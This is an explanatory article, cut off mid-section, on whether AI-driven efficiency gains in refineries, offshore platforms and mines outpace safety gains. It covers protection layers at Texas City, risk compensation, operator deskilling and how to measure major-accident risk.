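# Do efficiency gains from AI outpace safety gains in hazardous industries, and how should organisations weigh them?

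## Control functions, safety layers and what "outpace" means

Mines, oil refineries, chemical plants, offshore installations, factories and warehouses expose people to machinery or materials that can kill them. Companies in these industries are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to produce more at lower cost and to prevent accidents. Output is much easier to measure than safety, because a refinery meters its production every hour but may go decades between explosions. Partly for that reason, people disagree about whether safety keeps up with output. Some argue that the same technology raises both together, some that companies trade safety gains for more production, and some that nobody has measured the safety effect well enough to tell.

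The AI in dispute is mostly learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. In conventional automation, engineers write the rules. Many of the best-measured industrial systems are automated but only partly learned, so their records apply only in part to learned systems.

### One column, layer by layer

Plants that handle flammable or toxic material rely on several layers of protection, each meant to catch what the one before it missed. A distillation column shows how they fit together. It boils a liquid mixture to separate it, so that lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top while heavier ones leave at the bottom.

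On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a column during a start-up, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the event in a final report of March 2007. No learned system was involved, but the safety layers at Texas City are the ones that such a system would join or replace.

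Basic control keeps the process near its target. A transmitter measured the liquid level at the bottom of the column, and the control system could open or close an outlet valve to hold that level steady. A control function like this one changes the state of equipment or a process by setting a valve, a speed or a target value. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that a control system may also record the state of the plant, inform the operator and let them intervene.

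Alarms and the operator form the next layer. One alarm at Texas City was set to sound when the transmitter read 72% of its range, or 7.6 feet of liquid. A separate hardwired switch was set to trigger another at 7.9 feet. An alarm doesn't change anything in the plant itself, so somebody has to notice it, work out what is wrong and act in time.

An automatic trip takes that burden off the operator by bringing the plant to a safe state when control fails. This protective function is separate from control. Course slides from Purdue University describe the equipment behind a trip as a "last line of defense" and show it with its own sensor, logic and valve. On a column, a trip might cut off the feed when the level passes a limit. The Texas City column had no high-level trip, although Britain's safety regulator had recommended one to the industry after a 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven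 refinery. There, too, liquid had flowed into a column for hours with the outlet shut.

Relief valves back up all of this. They are mechanical and need no software. The column at Texas City had three, set to open at 40, 41 and 42 pounds per square inch. These valves keep the column from bursting, but they do not control where the released fluid goes.

None of the column's safety layers prevented the release during start-up. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the column, but the hardwired switch never sounded. An operator later closed the outlet valve, and the column filled for over three hours with nothing leaving it. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the base of the 170-foot column, and it gave false readings. At 11:16 a.m. it indicated 8.65 feet of liquid when the column held 67 feet. By 1:04 p.m. the reading had fallen to 7.9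 feet, although the column held 158. Ten minutes later liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, the pressure jumped to 63 pounds per square inch and all three relief valves opened. They sent the liquid to a drum too small to hold it, and it escaped through a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m.

Engineers quantify these layers with a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous deviation begins, then multiply by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. In an invented example, control fails dangerously once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip and the relief system each fail on one demand in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives one disaster in a million years.

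That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. At Texas City, a single transmitter fed the outlet-valve control, the operator's display and the first alarm, so one bad reading could disable three safeguards that look separate on a drawing. In the invented example, a fault of that kind removes the operator's protection and makes the disaster ten times as frequent. If the trip is lost as well, the disaster happens once in a thousand years.

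Pressure to keep producing can also lead staff to disable several safety layers at once. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a plant accident in which staff had put the pressure control in manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves, all to stop material from solidifying in the line. The day before the explosion at Texas City, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up and there was no time.

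### The scale of authority

A learned system's place in this arrangement depends on its authority, meaning what it may change without a person's approval. The table applies a five-step scale to a column with a full set of layers.

| Authority | Example on a column | What can still stop a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Flags a level transmitter that seems to be drifting | Engineers' judgement and every layer of the plant |
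| Advice to an operator | Recommends a lower feed rate | The operator, basic control, the trip and the relief valves |
| Changing target values within limits | Moves the level target between fixed bounds | The bounds, basic control, alarms, the trip and the relief valves |
| Direct control | Opens and closes the outlet valve | Alarms and the operator, the trip and the relief valves |
| Protective function | Decides when to cut off the feed | The relief valves and whatever lies downstream |

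The same model with the same error rate poses a different hazard in each row of the table. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) say the danger of a wrong output depends on what people use it for, whether they can detect the error independently, and whether they have time to detect it and respond. They wrote the report at the assurance company DNV for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator.

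Independent detection is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. If a few measurements such as pressure and temperature can define safe operation, a trip with its own sensors will catch a bad controller whatever went wrong inside the software. A person watching the screen is a weaker check. As Markussen and colleagues point out, a learned model may raise no alarm in a situation its training did not cover, and small deviations are hard to see. Bad data can also mislead the software and the operator at the same time, as the Texas City transmitter would have misled any advisory system that relied on it. A manual override is not independent either if it runs on the same hardware as the model.

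Standards for protective functions are strict and grade them by reliability, in bands called safety integrity levels. Requirements for control functions are looser because regulators assume that a separate layer will catch a control failure. Markussen and colleagues therefore expect AI to face a lower threshold in control than in protection, and in late 2024 they did not expect it to be used in safety functions in the near future. This reasoning is sound as long as the separate layer exists. On a column with no high-level trip, a learned controller could meet the looser requirements even though lives would depend on it.

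Low authority does not guarantee low risk either. A predictive maintenance model does not operate valves, but if managers service or test equipment less often because of its output, a dangerous fault can go unnoticed for longer. Markussen and colleagues list both changes among the risks they expect from AI offshore. The rows of the table describe how directly an error reaches the plant, so someone still has to ask what each output will change in practice.

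### Individual injuries and major accidents

"Safety" covers two kinds of harm with different causes. Individual injuries come mostly from falls, trips, crushing and vehicles. A major accident is a fire, explosion, toxic release or similar event that can kill several people. Hopkins (2009) observes in *Thinking about process safety* that most injuries and deaths at work come from everyday hazards, so injury statistics tend to measure how well a company manages those hazards. He cites Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable lost-time injury rate but managed its major hazards badly.

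The injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A site with 1,800 employees and one recordable injury a year per 100 employees will record about 18 injuries a year. Suppose that corrosion raises the yearly chance of an explosion there tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. In 99 years out of 100 there will still be no explosion, so the injury count will not show the increased danger.

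BP had this problem before Texas City. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a series of leaks and fires in 2000. Travers (2025), in *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, recalls that the site had a good lost-time injury record, but the company did not know how well it was controlling major hazards. Senior managers had no way to find out that this control was deteriorating until a catastrophic failure happened.

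The same thing happened in Texas. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to BP's chief executive for refining. Yet according to the CSB, the number of incidents in which material escaped from pipes or vessels rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's executives considered intervening further at the site but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The rate was crude even as a measure of injuries, because BP's formula counted a death the same as an injury.

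An independent panel led by former U.S. Secretary of State James Baker later reviewed BP's American refineries. In a statement reported by CBS News, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. A lack of major accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) warn in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* that years without a process accident can breed complacency while safeguards decay. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) adds that chance often determines whether a failure hurts anyone, and that bonuses linked to injury rates can discourage people from reporting injuries.

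The industry responded by measuring other things. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review published in March 2025, traces how the investigation led to a 2010 standard for process safety indicators, API RP 754. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, the upper two suited to public reporting across the industry and the lower two for use inside a single facility. Some are leading indicators, such as the number of demands on a trip, which should change before accident rates do. An AI camera system that keeps workers clear of forklifts may well reduce injuries, but that reduction would not show whether the risk of explosions had changed.

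### Three meanings of "outpace"

The claim that efficiency gains outpace safety gains can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

The simplest reading of "outpace" compares percentages. If output rises by 20% and injuries per tonne fall by 10%, efficiency has outpaced safety by this measure. But the two figures are percentages of different things, and knowing which is larger doesn't show whether more or fewer people get hurt.

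If "outpace" is measured in money, the two gains can be compared directly, but the result depends on a probability that nobody knows well. The Texas City refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, and the explosion there caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. Suppose a learned controller raises profit at such a site by 2%, or $20 million a year, and a safeguard halves the chance of an explosion on that scale. If the chance was one in fifty a year, the safeguard saves an expected $15 million annually, which is less than the controller earns. At one in twenty, it saves $37.5 million and is worth more than the controller. Neither estimate includes a value for the lives lost. British law requires that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which is a different test from comparing the value of the two gains.

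"Outpace" can also mean that evidence of efficiency gains arrives sooner than evidence of safety gains. A plant can often demonstrate a 3% gain in output within months. Halving a one-in-fifty yearly chance of explosion would be almost undetectable in that time. Even over a decade, the plant's chance of avoiding an explosion would rise only from about 82% to about 90%. In this sense efficiency nearly always outpaces safety, whether the plant has become much safer, slightly safer or less safe.

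### The break-even for total harm

For workers and neighbours, the question is whether total harm goes up or down. Let output rise by a fraction *g* and harm per unit of output fall by a fraction *s*. Total harm is output multiplied by harm per unit, so it changes by the factor

(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*).

Harm stays level when this factor equals 1. Dividing both sides by (1 + *g*) gives 1 − *s* = 1/(1 + *g*), and so the break-even is

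*s* = *g*/(1 + *g*).

With *g* = 20%, harm per unit must fall by 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, to keep total harm unchanged. If it falls by only 10%, the factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so total harm rises by 8% even though each tonne is safer to produce.

| Rise in output (*g*) | Break-even fall in harm per unit (*s*) | Change in total harm if *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | −5.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | −1% |
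| 20% | 16.7% | +8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | +35% |
| 100% | 50% | +80% |

The break-even is always a smaller percentage than the rise in output. With *g* = 20% and *s* = 18%, efficiency has outpaced safety in percentage terms, but total harm has still fallen by 1.6%. Comparing the percentages therefore slightly understates the safety gain, while a falling accident rate on its own can overstate it.

It is easy to use the wrong denominator when applying the formula. Companies usually state injury rates per hour worked, but *s* is based on units of output. Suppose that output rises by 20% while hours worked and injuries per hour stay the same. Injuries per unit fall by 16.7%, but the total number of injuries doesn't change. A company could truthfully report this as either a flat injury rate or a large safety improvement.

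The other mistake is to use one value of *s* for everything, when injuries and major accidents each need their own. If output rises by 20%, injuries per unit fall by 30% and major-accident risk per unit rises by 10%, then total injuries fall by 16% while total major-accident risk rises by 32%. Because injuries are much more common, a combined count would show an improvement.

A more basic limit of the formula is that some hazards do not follow output at all. Start-ups are the clearest case. Amoco, which owned Texas City before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and found incidents ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running; an industry body put the ratio at five. If Amoco's ratio is read as a risk per hour, a unit that runs normally for 8,000 hours a year and spends another 100 starting up faces as much risk from start-ups as from 1,000 normal hours, about a ninth of its total.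 A controller that halved the start-up time and let the unit run normally for the hours saved would cut the total risk by 5% and raise output slightly. The formula (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) does not represent this source of joint improvement. A controller that raised output through more frequent restarts would instead increase the risk.

Inventory, the number of people nearby and staffing also affect risk independently of output. A vessel full of flammable liquid holds the same fuel for a fire whether the plant runs fast or slowly. Everyone who died at Texas City was in or near contractors' trailers, which BP had placed close to the column to serve maintenance work on neighbouring units. One control-room operator was running three units that day, although an earlier assessment had recommended a second operator for every start-up of the unit with the column. An AI system that allowed a company to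 cut control-room staff could change the risk of a major accident without increasing output, and for hazards of that kind the analyst has to estimate the change in risk directly.

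## The view that AI raises output and safety together

Some events both disrupt production and endanger workers. When a compressor fails without warning, production stops, a crew has to make urgent repairs, and the equipment has to be restarted, when accidents are more likely than in normal operation. People who see no conflict between output and safety base their argument on events like this. If a machine-learning system prevents the failure, the company keeps producing and its workers avoid the danger.

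The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the trade association of American refiners and petrochemical makers, says the same AI systems improve efficiency and protect people. Its members mostly use these systems rather than sell them, as does the Norwegian oil company Equinor. Siemens Energy, Honeywell and Fujitsu, which supply several of the best-known examples, have products to sell.

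The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that brings together governments, employers and workers, has no such interest. Its *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025) finds that well-designed digital tools can reduce accidents and disease while improving productivity. However, the ILO relied largely on published work and interviews, and some of its examples come from companies describing their own products. It also calls for more research on long-term effects.

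### Fewer people in the dangerous place

Removing the crew from a platform makes it cheaper to run and means that an explosion there kills nobody. The same reasoning applies to driverless haul trucks in mines and to robots at furnaces. The ILO describes robots stirring metal at 2,000°C so that no worker has to stand in the sparks with an oxygen lance.

Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development that Aker BP is building in the North Sea, takes this idea further than any earlier Norwegian project. Operators will run its three platforms from a control room in Stavanger. Munin will have no permanent crew, and Hugin B, which holds wellheads, will normally be empty. Hugin A will have a crew for the first few years, but the company hopes eventually to leave it empty for four weeks out of every six. According to Aker BP's *Third quarter 2026 results* (2026), production should start in summer 2027.

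Little of this depends on machine learning. Lars Høier, who led the project, told Beckman that the control system was conventional (*Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*, 2024). According to Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*, the AI agents in use from the first day handle only maintenance and planning. Høier gave efficiency, cost, emissions and value as the reasons for choosing remote operation. Those reasons are compatible with a joint gain, since a design chosen to save money can still keep people out of danger.

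Published risk figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, puts the rate of fatal occupational accidents on Norwegian production platforms at 0.17 deaths per 100 million hours aboard, including time off duty. For major accidents, he suggests that an earlier estimate of 0.59 may have halved, which would bring the combined rate to about 0.47. Helicopter travel is far more dangerous per hour, at 80 deaths per 100 million hours of flight. A two-week stay of 336 hours therefore carries a risk of death of about 1.6 in a million, and a return journey with two hours in the air adds about the same risk.

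A worker who no longer goes offshore avoids both risks. But on these figures, two day trips by helicopter are about as dangerous as one two-week stay, so the gain depends on how many visits an unmanned platform still needs. Visitors can also arrive by ship and cross a gangway, which is also hazardous. Offshore Energy's *Norway* reports on a walkway incident at Tambar, another normally unmanned Aker BP platform. The regulator concluded that in slightly different circumstances the incident could have caused a large release of hydrocarbons.

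An empty platform also has nobody aboard to smell gas or hear a failing bearing. Aker BP plans to compensate with more instruments, more remotely operated equipment and robots. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* describes a trial in which a robot on the Edvard Grieg platform took photographs, temperatures and gas readings on scheduled rounds. These rounds can reasonably replace a technician looking for leaks, but they are less suited to finding corrosion inside a pipe or under insulation, which a camera may not show until the pipe leaks. With fewer maintenance visits, the company also has fewer chances to find that corrosion.

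Operators' ability to respond to trouble is harder to replace than their ability to notice it. Havtil's 2026 audit of the control room, *Rapport tilsyn Aker BP Yggdrasil industriell IKT instrumenterte sikkerhetsfunksjoner*, notes that two operators will eventually monitor and run the area and also handle faults and accidents. A 2025 workload study identified high workload as a risk and found that the operators' tasks could conflict, even assuming all the new digital tools worked as planned. Losing power or communications from shore could also weaken the operators' ability to make the platforms safe. However, the project told the regulator that its process shutdown functions rely on neither the process control system nor the subsea transmitters. If so, one faulty transmitter should not disable both control and protection, as it could have at Texas City.

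Havtil's *Aker BP Munin and SOV emergency preparedness telecommunications technical safety and logistics* (2026) lists six regulatory breaches at Munin, including one concerning the risk assessment for early fire detection in a switchboard room. Aker BP can correct them all before production starts, so the audits are evidence of unfinished work rather than a dangerous platform.

Høier cited Ivar Aasen, a platform that Aker BP already ran from Trondheim, as evidence that remote control is safe. But when the company planned the move to onshore control, about 70 people worked on the platform and only four were control-room operators, according to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*. Ivar Aasen's record is therefore some evidence about controlling a crewed platform remotely, but little evidence about removing the crew.

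Deaths are too rare to settle whether AI raises output and safety together. When Vinnem wrote, the last death on a Norwegian production platform had been in 2009. Aker BP could publish hours spent offshore, journeys made, hydrocarbon leaks per platform and the time taken to detect each leak. In its account of Yggdrasil, the company promises safe and efficient operations but includes none of these measures, and there is no operating record yet. Even leak counts would take years to be informative, because the whole Norwegian shelf has only about three events a month that could become a major accident.

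Regulators would also need a standard for judging the results. *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (2021) concludes that no applicable risk criteria exist for unmanned platforms and that the criteria for crewed platforms are unsuitable for them.

### Steadier control

Under any controller, temperature swings around its target. A large enough swing trips the plant, which stops production and leads to a restart. A controller that reduces the swings should therefore increase output and reduce the number of dangerous moments.

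Suppose a trip limit is 6 degrees above the target temperature, and temperature swings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Without a trip, the temperature would be over the limit 0.135% of the time. If a better controller reduced the standard deviation to 1.5 degrees, the limit would be four standard deviations from the target instead of three, and the temperature would be over it about 0.003% of the time.

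The company may then move the target closer to the limit, because many processes yield more there. If it raises the target by 1 degree, the process is above the limit about 0.043% of the time, less than a third of the share before control became steadier. Output and safety have then both improved. If it raises the target by 1.5 degrees, the whole safety gain disappears. Steadier control makes it possible to improve both, but managers decide how much of the gain to keep as safety.

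There is more to gain during start-up, because operators make many changes in a short time. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, says in the trade magazine POWER that pumps and compressors must restart in a precise order and that one misstep can mean losing a week's production. His company supplies the control systems for Yggdrasil, which will use automated sequences for this and aims to start up at the press of a button. A sequence that checked the outlet valve's position before continuing might have prevented the overfilling at Texas City.

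These sequences are not necessarily learned. Koch argues that variable answers are acceptable in a drafted report but a risk in a process plant, and he wants AI to work with fixed control logic while people keep the final authority. His position is stronger than the claim that a learned controller will make better decisions than the operators.

A fixed sequence can still contain a mistake, which it will repeat every time it runs. Havtil found about 1,800 sequences at Yggdrasil, most for operating wells. Engineers had tested individual sequences in a simulator, which the regulator considered useful for finding errors early. But the company had not set criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences, and it had not tested how operators would cope with several running at once.

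A learned system can also help operators stop a deviation before it causes a trip. Chevron and Honeywell announced a project of this kind in October 2024. AFPM says the project is expected to include software that recommends specific actions when an alarm sounds, which would reduce both lost profit and process safety incidents, though these benefits were forecast rather than observed.

To confirm this mechanism, a company would have to compare trip demands per operating hour and per start-up, and time spent outside normal limits, before and after introducing the new system. It would also have to report any trips that staff had bypassed and any limits they had moved, since either can lower the count without making the plant safer. Neither Koch nor AFPM gives these figures, though refineries may already collect some of them as internal process safety indicators.

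### Faults found before a breakdown

A worn bearing usually vibrates or heats up before it fails. A model that has learned a machine's normal readings can flag the change, so engineers can schedule the repair instead of waiting for a breakdown. If Amoco's tenfold start-up risk is again read as a risk per hour, a 24-hour restart carries as much risk as ten days of normal running. Avoiding the restart and running normally for those 24 hours saves nine days' worth of normal running risk.

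Equinor has one of the largest programmes of this kind, with 24,000 sensors on more than 700 rotating machines (Equinor, 2026). The company says the programme has been worth $120 million since 2020 and makes sudden shutdowns less likely, which reduces the burning of gas in flares. AFPM names ExxonMobil, Chevron, Phillips 66, Flint Hills Resources, LyondellBasell and BASF as users of similar systems.

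Of the four mechanisms, this one probably links money and safety most directly, because avoiding a breakdown helps both without a trade-off. But the $120 million measures only the financial benefit. Equinor says in its summary that the programme improves safety, but does not quantify the improvement. The relevant measures would be unplanned shutdowns and restarts per machine, releases from seals and pipes, and the share of failures that the model missed.

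The benefit also depends on whether managers keep up routine inspections. If they do, a fault the model misses leaves the plant roughly where it was before, but if they cut inspections because the model seems reliable, faults it cannot detect will last longer. For example, sensors on a compressor don't detect corrosion in the pipe leading to it. An emergency valve is even harder to monitor because it sits motionless until needed, and a hidden fault may appear only during a test. A company that claims a safety benefit would therefore have to show that it has kept up its tests and inspections.

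### Cameras and sensors that do not tire

Software can monitor every camera on a site all day, whereas human supervisors can watch only part of the site for part of a shift. It can warn a worker who steps into a forklift's path and record where such near misses cluster. These warnings and records can help prevent accidents and the stoppages they cause.

According to AFPM, ExxonMobil uses computer vision in its refineries to alert staff to hazards. Marathon Petroleum uses Flyscan, which scans from a patrol plane for pipeline leaks and for machinery on the ground that might damage the pipelines. Flyscan addresses the risk of major accidents, while most workplace cameras are used to detect the causes of individual injuries. AFPM says that Flyscan is more sensitive and accurate than human observers but gives no detection rates.

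An Observer article promoting Fujitsu's FieldWorkArena makes the bolder claim that safety issues will not be missed because AI agents "never tire". A system can watch continuously and still fail to recognise a hazard, but continuous watching is valuable. A supervisor who is present 5% of the time and notices 80% of hazards while there catches 4% of the total, whereas a camera that never stops and recognises only half catches 50%.

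However, the people who receive the alerts do tire. Suppose the software checks 10,000 scenes a day, of which ten are hazardous. It recognises five of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe scenes. Staff then get about 100 false alarms for every five real ones, and many will stop paying attention. The ILO warns that workers can also rely too heavily on automated warnings and stop watching for danger themselves, so that a late alert leads to an accident. It adds that safety monitoring can turn into surveillance and penalties, which create distrust.

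In one of the larger deployments, Turkey's confederation of employers' associations began a project in 2022 with Intenseye, which sells video analysis, to support 200 companies. The ILO says that participating companies have reported fewer accidents, but not how many fewer, or whether accidents also fell at similar companies without the system. Intenseye's systems have captured over 15 million unsafe acts and conditions across more than 25 countries, but that total grows as cameras are added, so it cannot show that workplaces have become safer. A convincing test would compare injuries per hour worked at sites with and without the system, and have independent observers check how many hazards it missed.

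A 12-month trial on a British high-speed railway project, which began in 2021, comes closer to the right measure because it tracked exposure to the hazard itself. Nobody had to wait years for cases of deafness to learn whether it had worked. Workers wore ear defenders that recorded the noise around them and at the ear, and the readings revealed hazards that conventional assessments had overlooked. According to the ILO, changes based on the data contributed to a 50% reduction in overall noise exposure. The reduction depended on people changing how they worked. If other sites could repeat that result, delaying the use of these ear defenders would leave more workers with damaged hearing.

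## The view that production uses up the safety gain

Managers who have made a process safer can keep the improvement or use it to produce more, and many safety researchers expect them to choose production. An old example is the miner's safety lamp, which Humphry Davy designed in 1815 so that its flame would not ignite methane. The psychologist James Reason writes in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that mine owners then sent men into seams that had been too gassy to work, and that explosions became more frequent.

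A company that installs a better controller may run a safer plant for a while, then raise production until the plant is as dangerous as before. Researchers call this behaviour risk compensation. If it is common, many of the joint gains in safety and efficiency that people expect from AI will be temporary.

### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, spent decades studying control and safety in process plants. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes daily work as movement within three boundaries. Beyond the first the company fails financially, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

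Production can use up the safety gain without anyone deciding to be less safe. People do the same task a little differently from day to day, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort.

Multiple safety layers make the drift harder to see. If a technician bypasses one safeguard, usually nothing happens, because the others still work. Whether the bypass is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which the technician can't see. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Different people had made decisions about the ship's stability, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule, each trying to save time or money.

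Rasmussen concluded that if engineers design a controller to widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, people will probably adapt by using the extra room. If the new design also makes loss of control more sudden, the plant can end up less safe than before.

Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, applies a similar idea to individual choices. In a passage quoted in AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), he says that people can rarely be both efficient and thorough. When the demand for output is high, they cut back on thoroughness until they meet it. When the demand for safety is high, they give up efficiency instead.

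According to Reason's *In Search of Safety* (2008), an accident or a frightening near miss persuades a company's managers to spend more on safeguards, but they then "forget to be afraid" and move money and people back to production. In his account, as the company drifts towards danger, more incidents and pressure from regulators and the public push it back towards safety. But where accidents are very rare, a company can drift a long way before it has one.

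In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) makes the boldest claim, that people will exploit any improvement to work harder and faster. He calls this the "law of stretched systems" and credits it to Rasmussen and Larry Hirschhorn. He quotes a review of military equipment that designers had meant to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks. Commanders used it to demand more from its operators.

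Some people in mining already expect to use safety technology this way. North American Mining's *Issues in collision avoidance* (2025) quotes an interviewee, Savit, as saying that driver-assistance systems could let staffed vehicles travel faster, or closer together, in zones they share with driverless ones. This is a forecast, but it assumes that the safety gain, which no one has yet measured, can be used to increase production.

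A near-disaster on the Norwegian platform Snorre A in November 2004 shows how production pressure works in practice. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes an operation to abandon a damaged well so that a new one could use its slot. Engineers first planned to leave the lower section of the well sealed. They later decided to open it, which exposed the well to a reservoir pressure of up to 325 bar when its backup barrier could withstand only 94 bar.

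The staff had scheduled a meeting to review the risks, but postponed it by a week because of a scheduling clash. Then the rig became available two days early, and they cancelled the meeting and started the job rather than leave the rig idle. On 28 November gas escaped from the well and bubbled up through the sea around the platform. The crew regained control and nobody was hurt. SINTEF notes that nobody knows whether the review would have caught the problem.

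Cases like this are good evidence that drift happens but weak evidence of how often it leads to disaster. Investigators start from an accident and look for the shortcuts that preceded it, but the same shortcuts may be just as common at plants that never have an accident. Rasmussen's model doesn't predict how fast a company will drift or where it will stop. The agreement among these researchers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read and built on one another's work.

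### A steadier controller and a higher target

In the earlier temperature example, managers could cancel the safety benefit of steadier control by raising the target. Suppose a learned controller halves the standard deviation from 2 degrees to 1. At the original target, 6 degrees below the limit, the temperature would almost never reach the limit. If managers raise the target by 3 degrees, the limit is again three standard deviations away. Ignoring the trip, the temperature then exceeds the limit 0.135% of the time, as it did with the old controller, but the plant produces more.

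In general, if the limit is *L* and managers want to keep it *z* standard deviations from the target, they set the target at *L* − *zσ*. When the standard deviation falls from *σ*₁ to *σ*₂, they can raise the target by

*z*(*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)

without changing the share of time above the limit. In the example, this is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 degrees.

That calculation assumes that the controller always performs as well as it did when engineers measured it. Suppose instead that 1% of the time it meets conditions its training did not cover, and the standard deviation then goes back to 2 degrees. Suppose also that output rises by 1% for each degree, and that a cooling failure heats the process by half a degree a minute.

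| Controller and target | Change in output | Time above limit, controller always steady | Time above limit, controller unsteady 1% of the time | Minutes from target to limit after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller, original target | None | Does not apply | 0.135% (old controller) | 12 |
| New controller, original target | None | Almost zero | 0.001% | 12 |
| New controller, target raised 1 degree | +1% | 0.00003% | 0.006% | 10 |
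| New controller, target raised 2 degrees | +2% | 0.003% | 0.026% | 8 |
| New controller, target raised 3 degrees | +3% | 0.135% | 0.2% | 6 |

With the target raised by 3 degrees, the process is above the limit about 50% more often than it was under the old controller. The new controller is better most of the time. But during the bad 1%, the limit is only one and a half standard deviations away, and the process is far more likely to cross it than it was under the old controller.

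The last column shows that if cooling fails, operators have half as long to respond before the temperature reaches the limit. The percentages don't measure this loss. The plant can spend the same share of time above the limit and still be harder to bring back under control, which is a simple example of Rasmussen's warning about recovery.

The number of trips can rise even if the share of time spent above the limit stays the same. A faster controller tends to correct each swing sooner. If each excursion lasts half as long, the temperature has to cross the limit twice as often to spend the same total time above it. Every crossing is a demand on the trip, so the trip has twice as many chances to fail.

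However, using some of the margin is not always a mistake. With the target raised by 2 degrees, output is 2% higher and the process is above the limit about a fifth as often as before, even allowing for the controller's bad periods. Rasmussen himself thought that operating near a well-understood boundary could be safer than insisting on an excessive margin that people under pressure would erode unpredictably. A company that chose 2 degrees would still need to check that eight minutes is enough time to deal with a cooling failure.

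### Operators who lose practice

Those eight minutes are only useful if the operator knows what to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes this less likely. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use, and they are poor at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. The failures they have to handle are also unusual and require more skill than normal operation.

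Bainbridge also noticed that good automatic control can hide a developing fault. If a cooler is slowly fouling, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further each day to keep the temperature on target. The operator sees a steady reading until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator moving the valve by hand would probably have noticed the change earlier.

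The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned to run it manually, but their successors never get that experience. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable automation might need the most operator training, and suggested short periods of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator.

Whether this makes a plant more dangerous depends on how much less often the controller fails and how much more often the operator misses an alarm. In the earlier example of safety layers, control failed once in ten years and the operator missed one alarm in ten. If a learned controller fails only a third as often, but lack of practice makes the operator miss three alarms in ten, the two effects cancel. If the operator misses more than three in ten, the plant is more dangerous than before.

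Recent studies have measured this loss of skill, though mostly outside industrial control rooms. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI in some examinations to highlight possible growths. In examinations without the AI, they found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It is still useful because it measured how well people perform when the system is off.

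Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI learn a skill in the first place. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The trial supports Bainbridge's concern about the second generation of operators, but a short programming exercise differs greatly from years of training in a control room.

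Process plants are also losing experience as experienced staff retire and younger staff change jobs more often. In *AI and Process Safety*, a 2024 conference paper, Frank considers whether AI could fill the gap. He found errors and omissions when he asked AI for help with process-safety questions, and he urges caution, especially for less experienced staff. These staff are the least likely to spot a wrong answer, although they are the most likely to need the help.

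A plant could test its own operators fairly cheaply by giving them the same simulated faults, without AI assistance, before adoption and again a year or two later. It could then compare how many faults they diagnosed and how quickly. Without such a test, a company could easily assume that its operators are skilled just because the control room is quiet.

### How complete is the compensation?

Road safety provides better evidence on risk compensation than industry does, because millions of people drive and crashes are common enough to count. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version of the theory, risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Any safeguard they notice would then achieve little in the long run. Rasmussen agreed that people adapt, but he thought they respond to how controllable the activity feels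 and doubted that they track risk itself.

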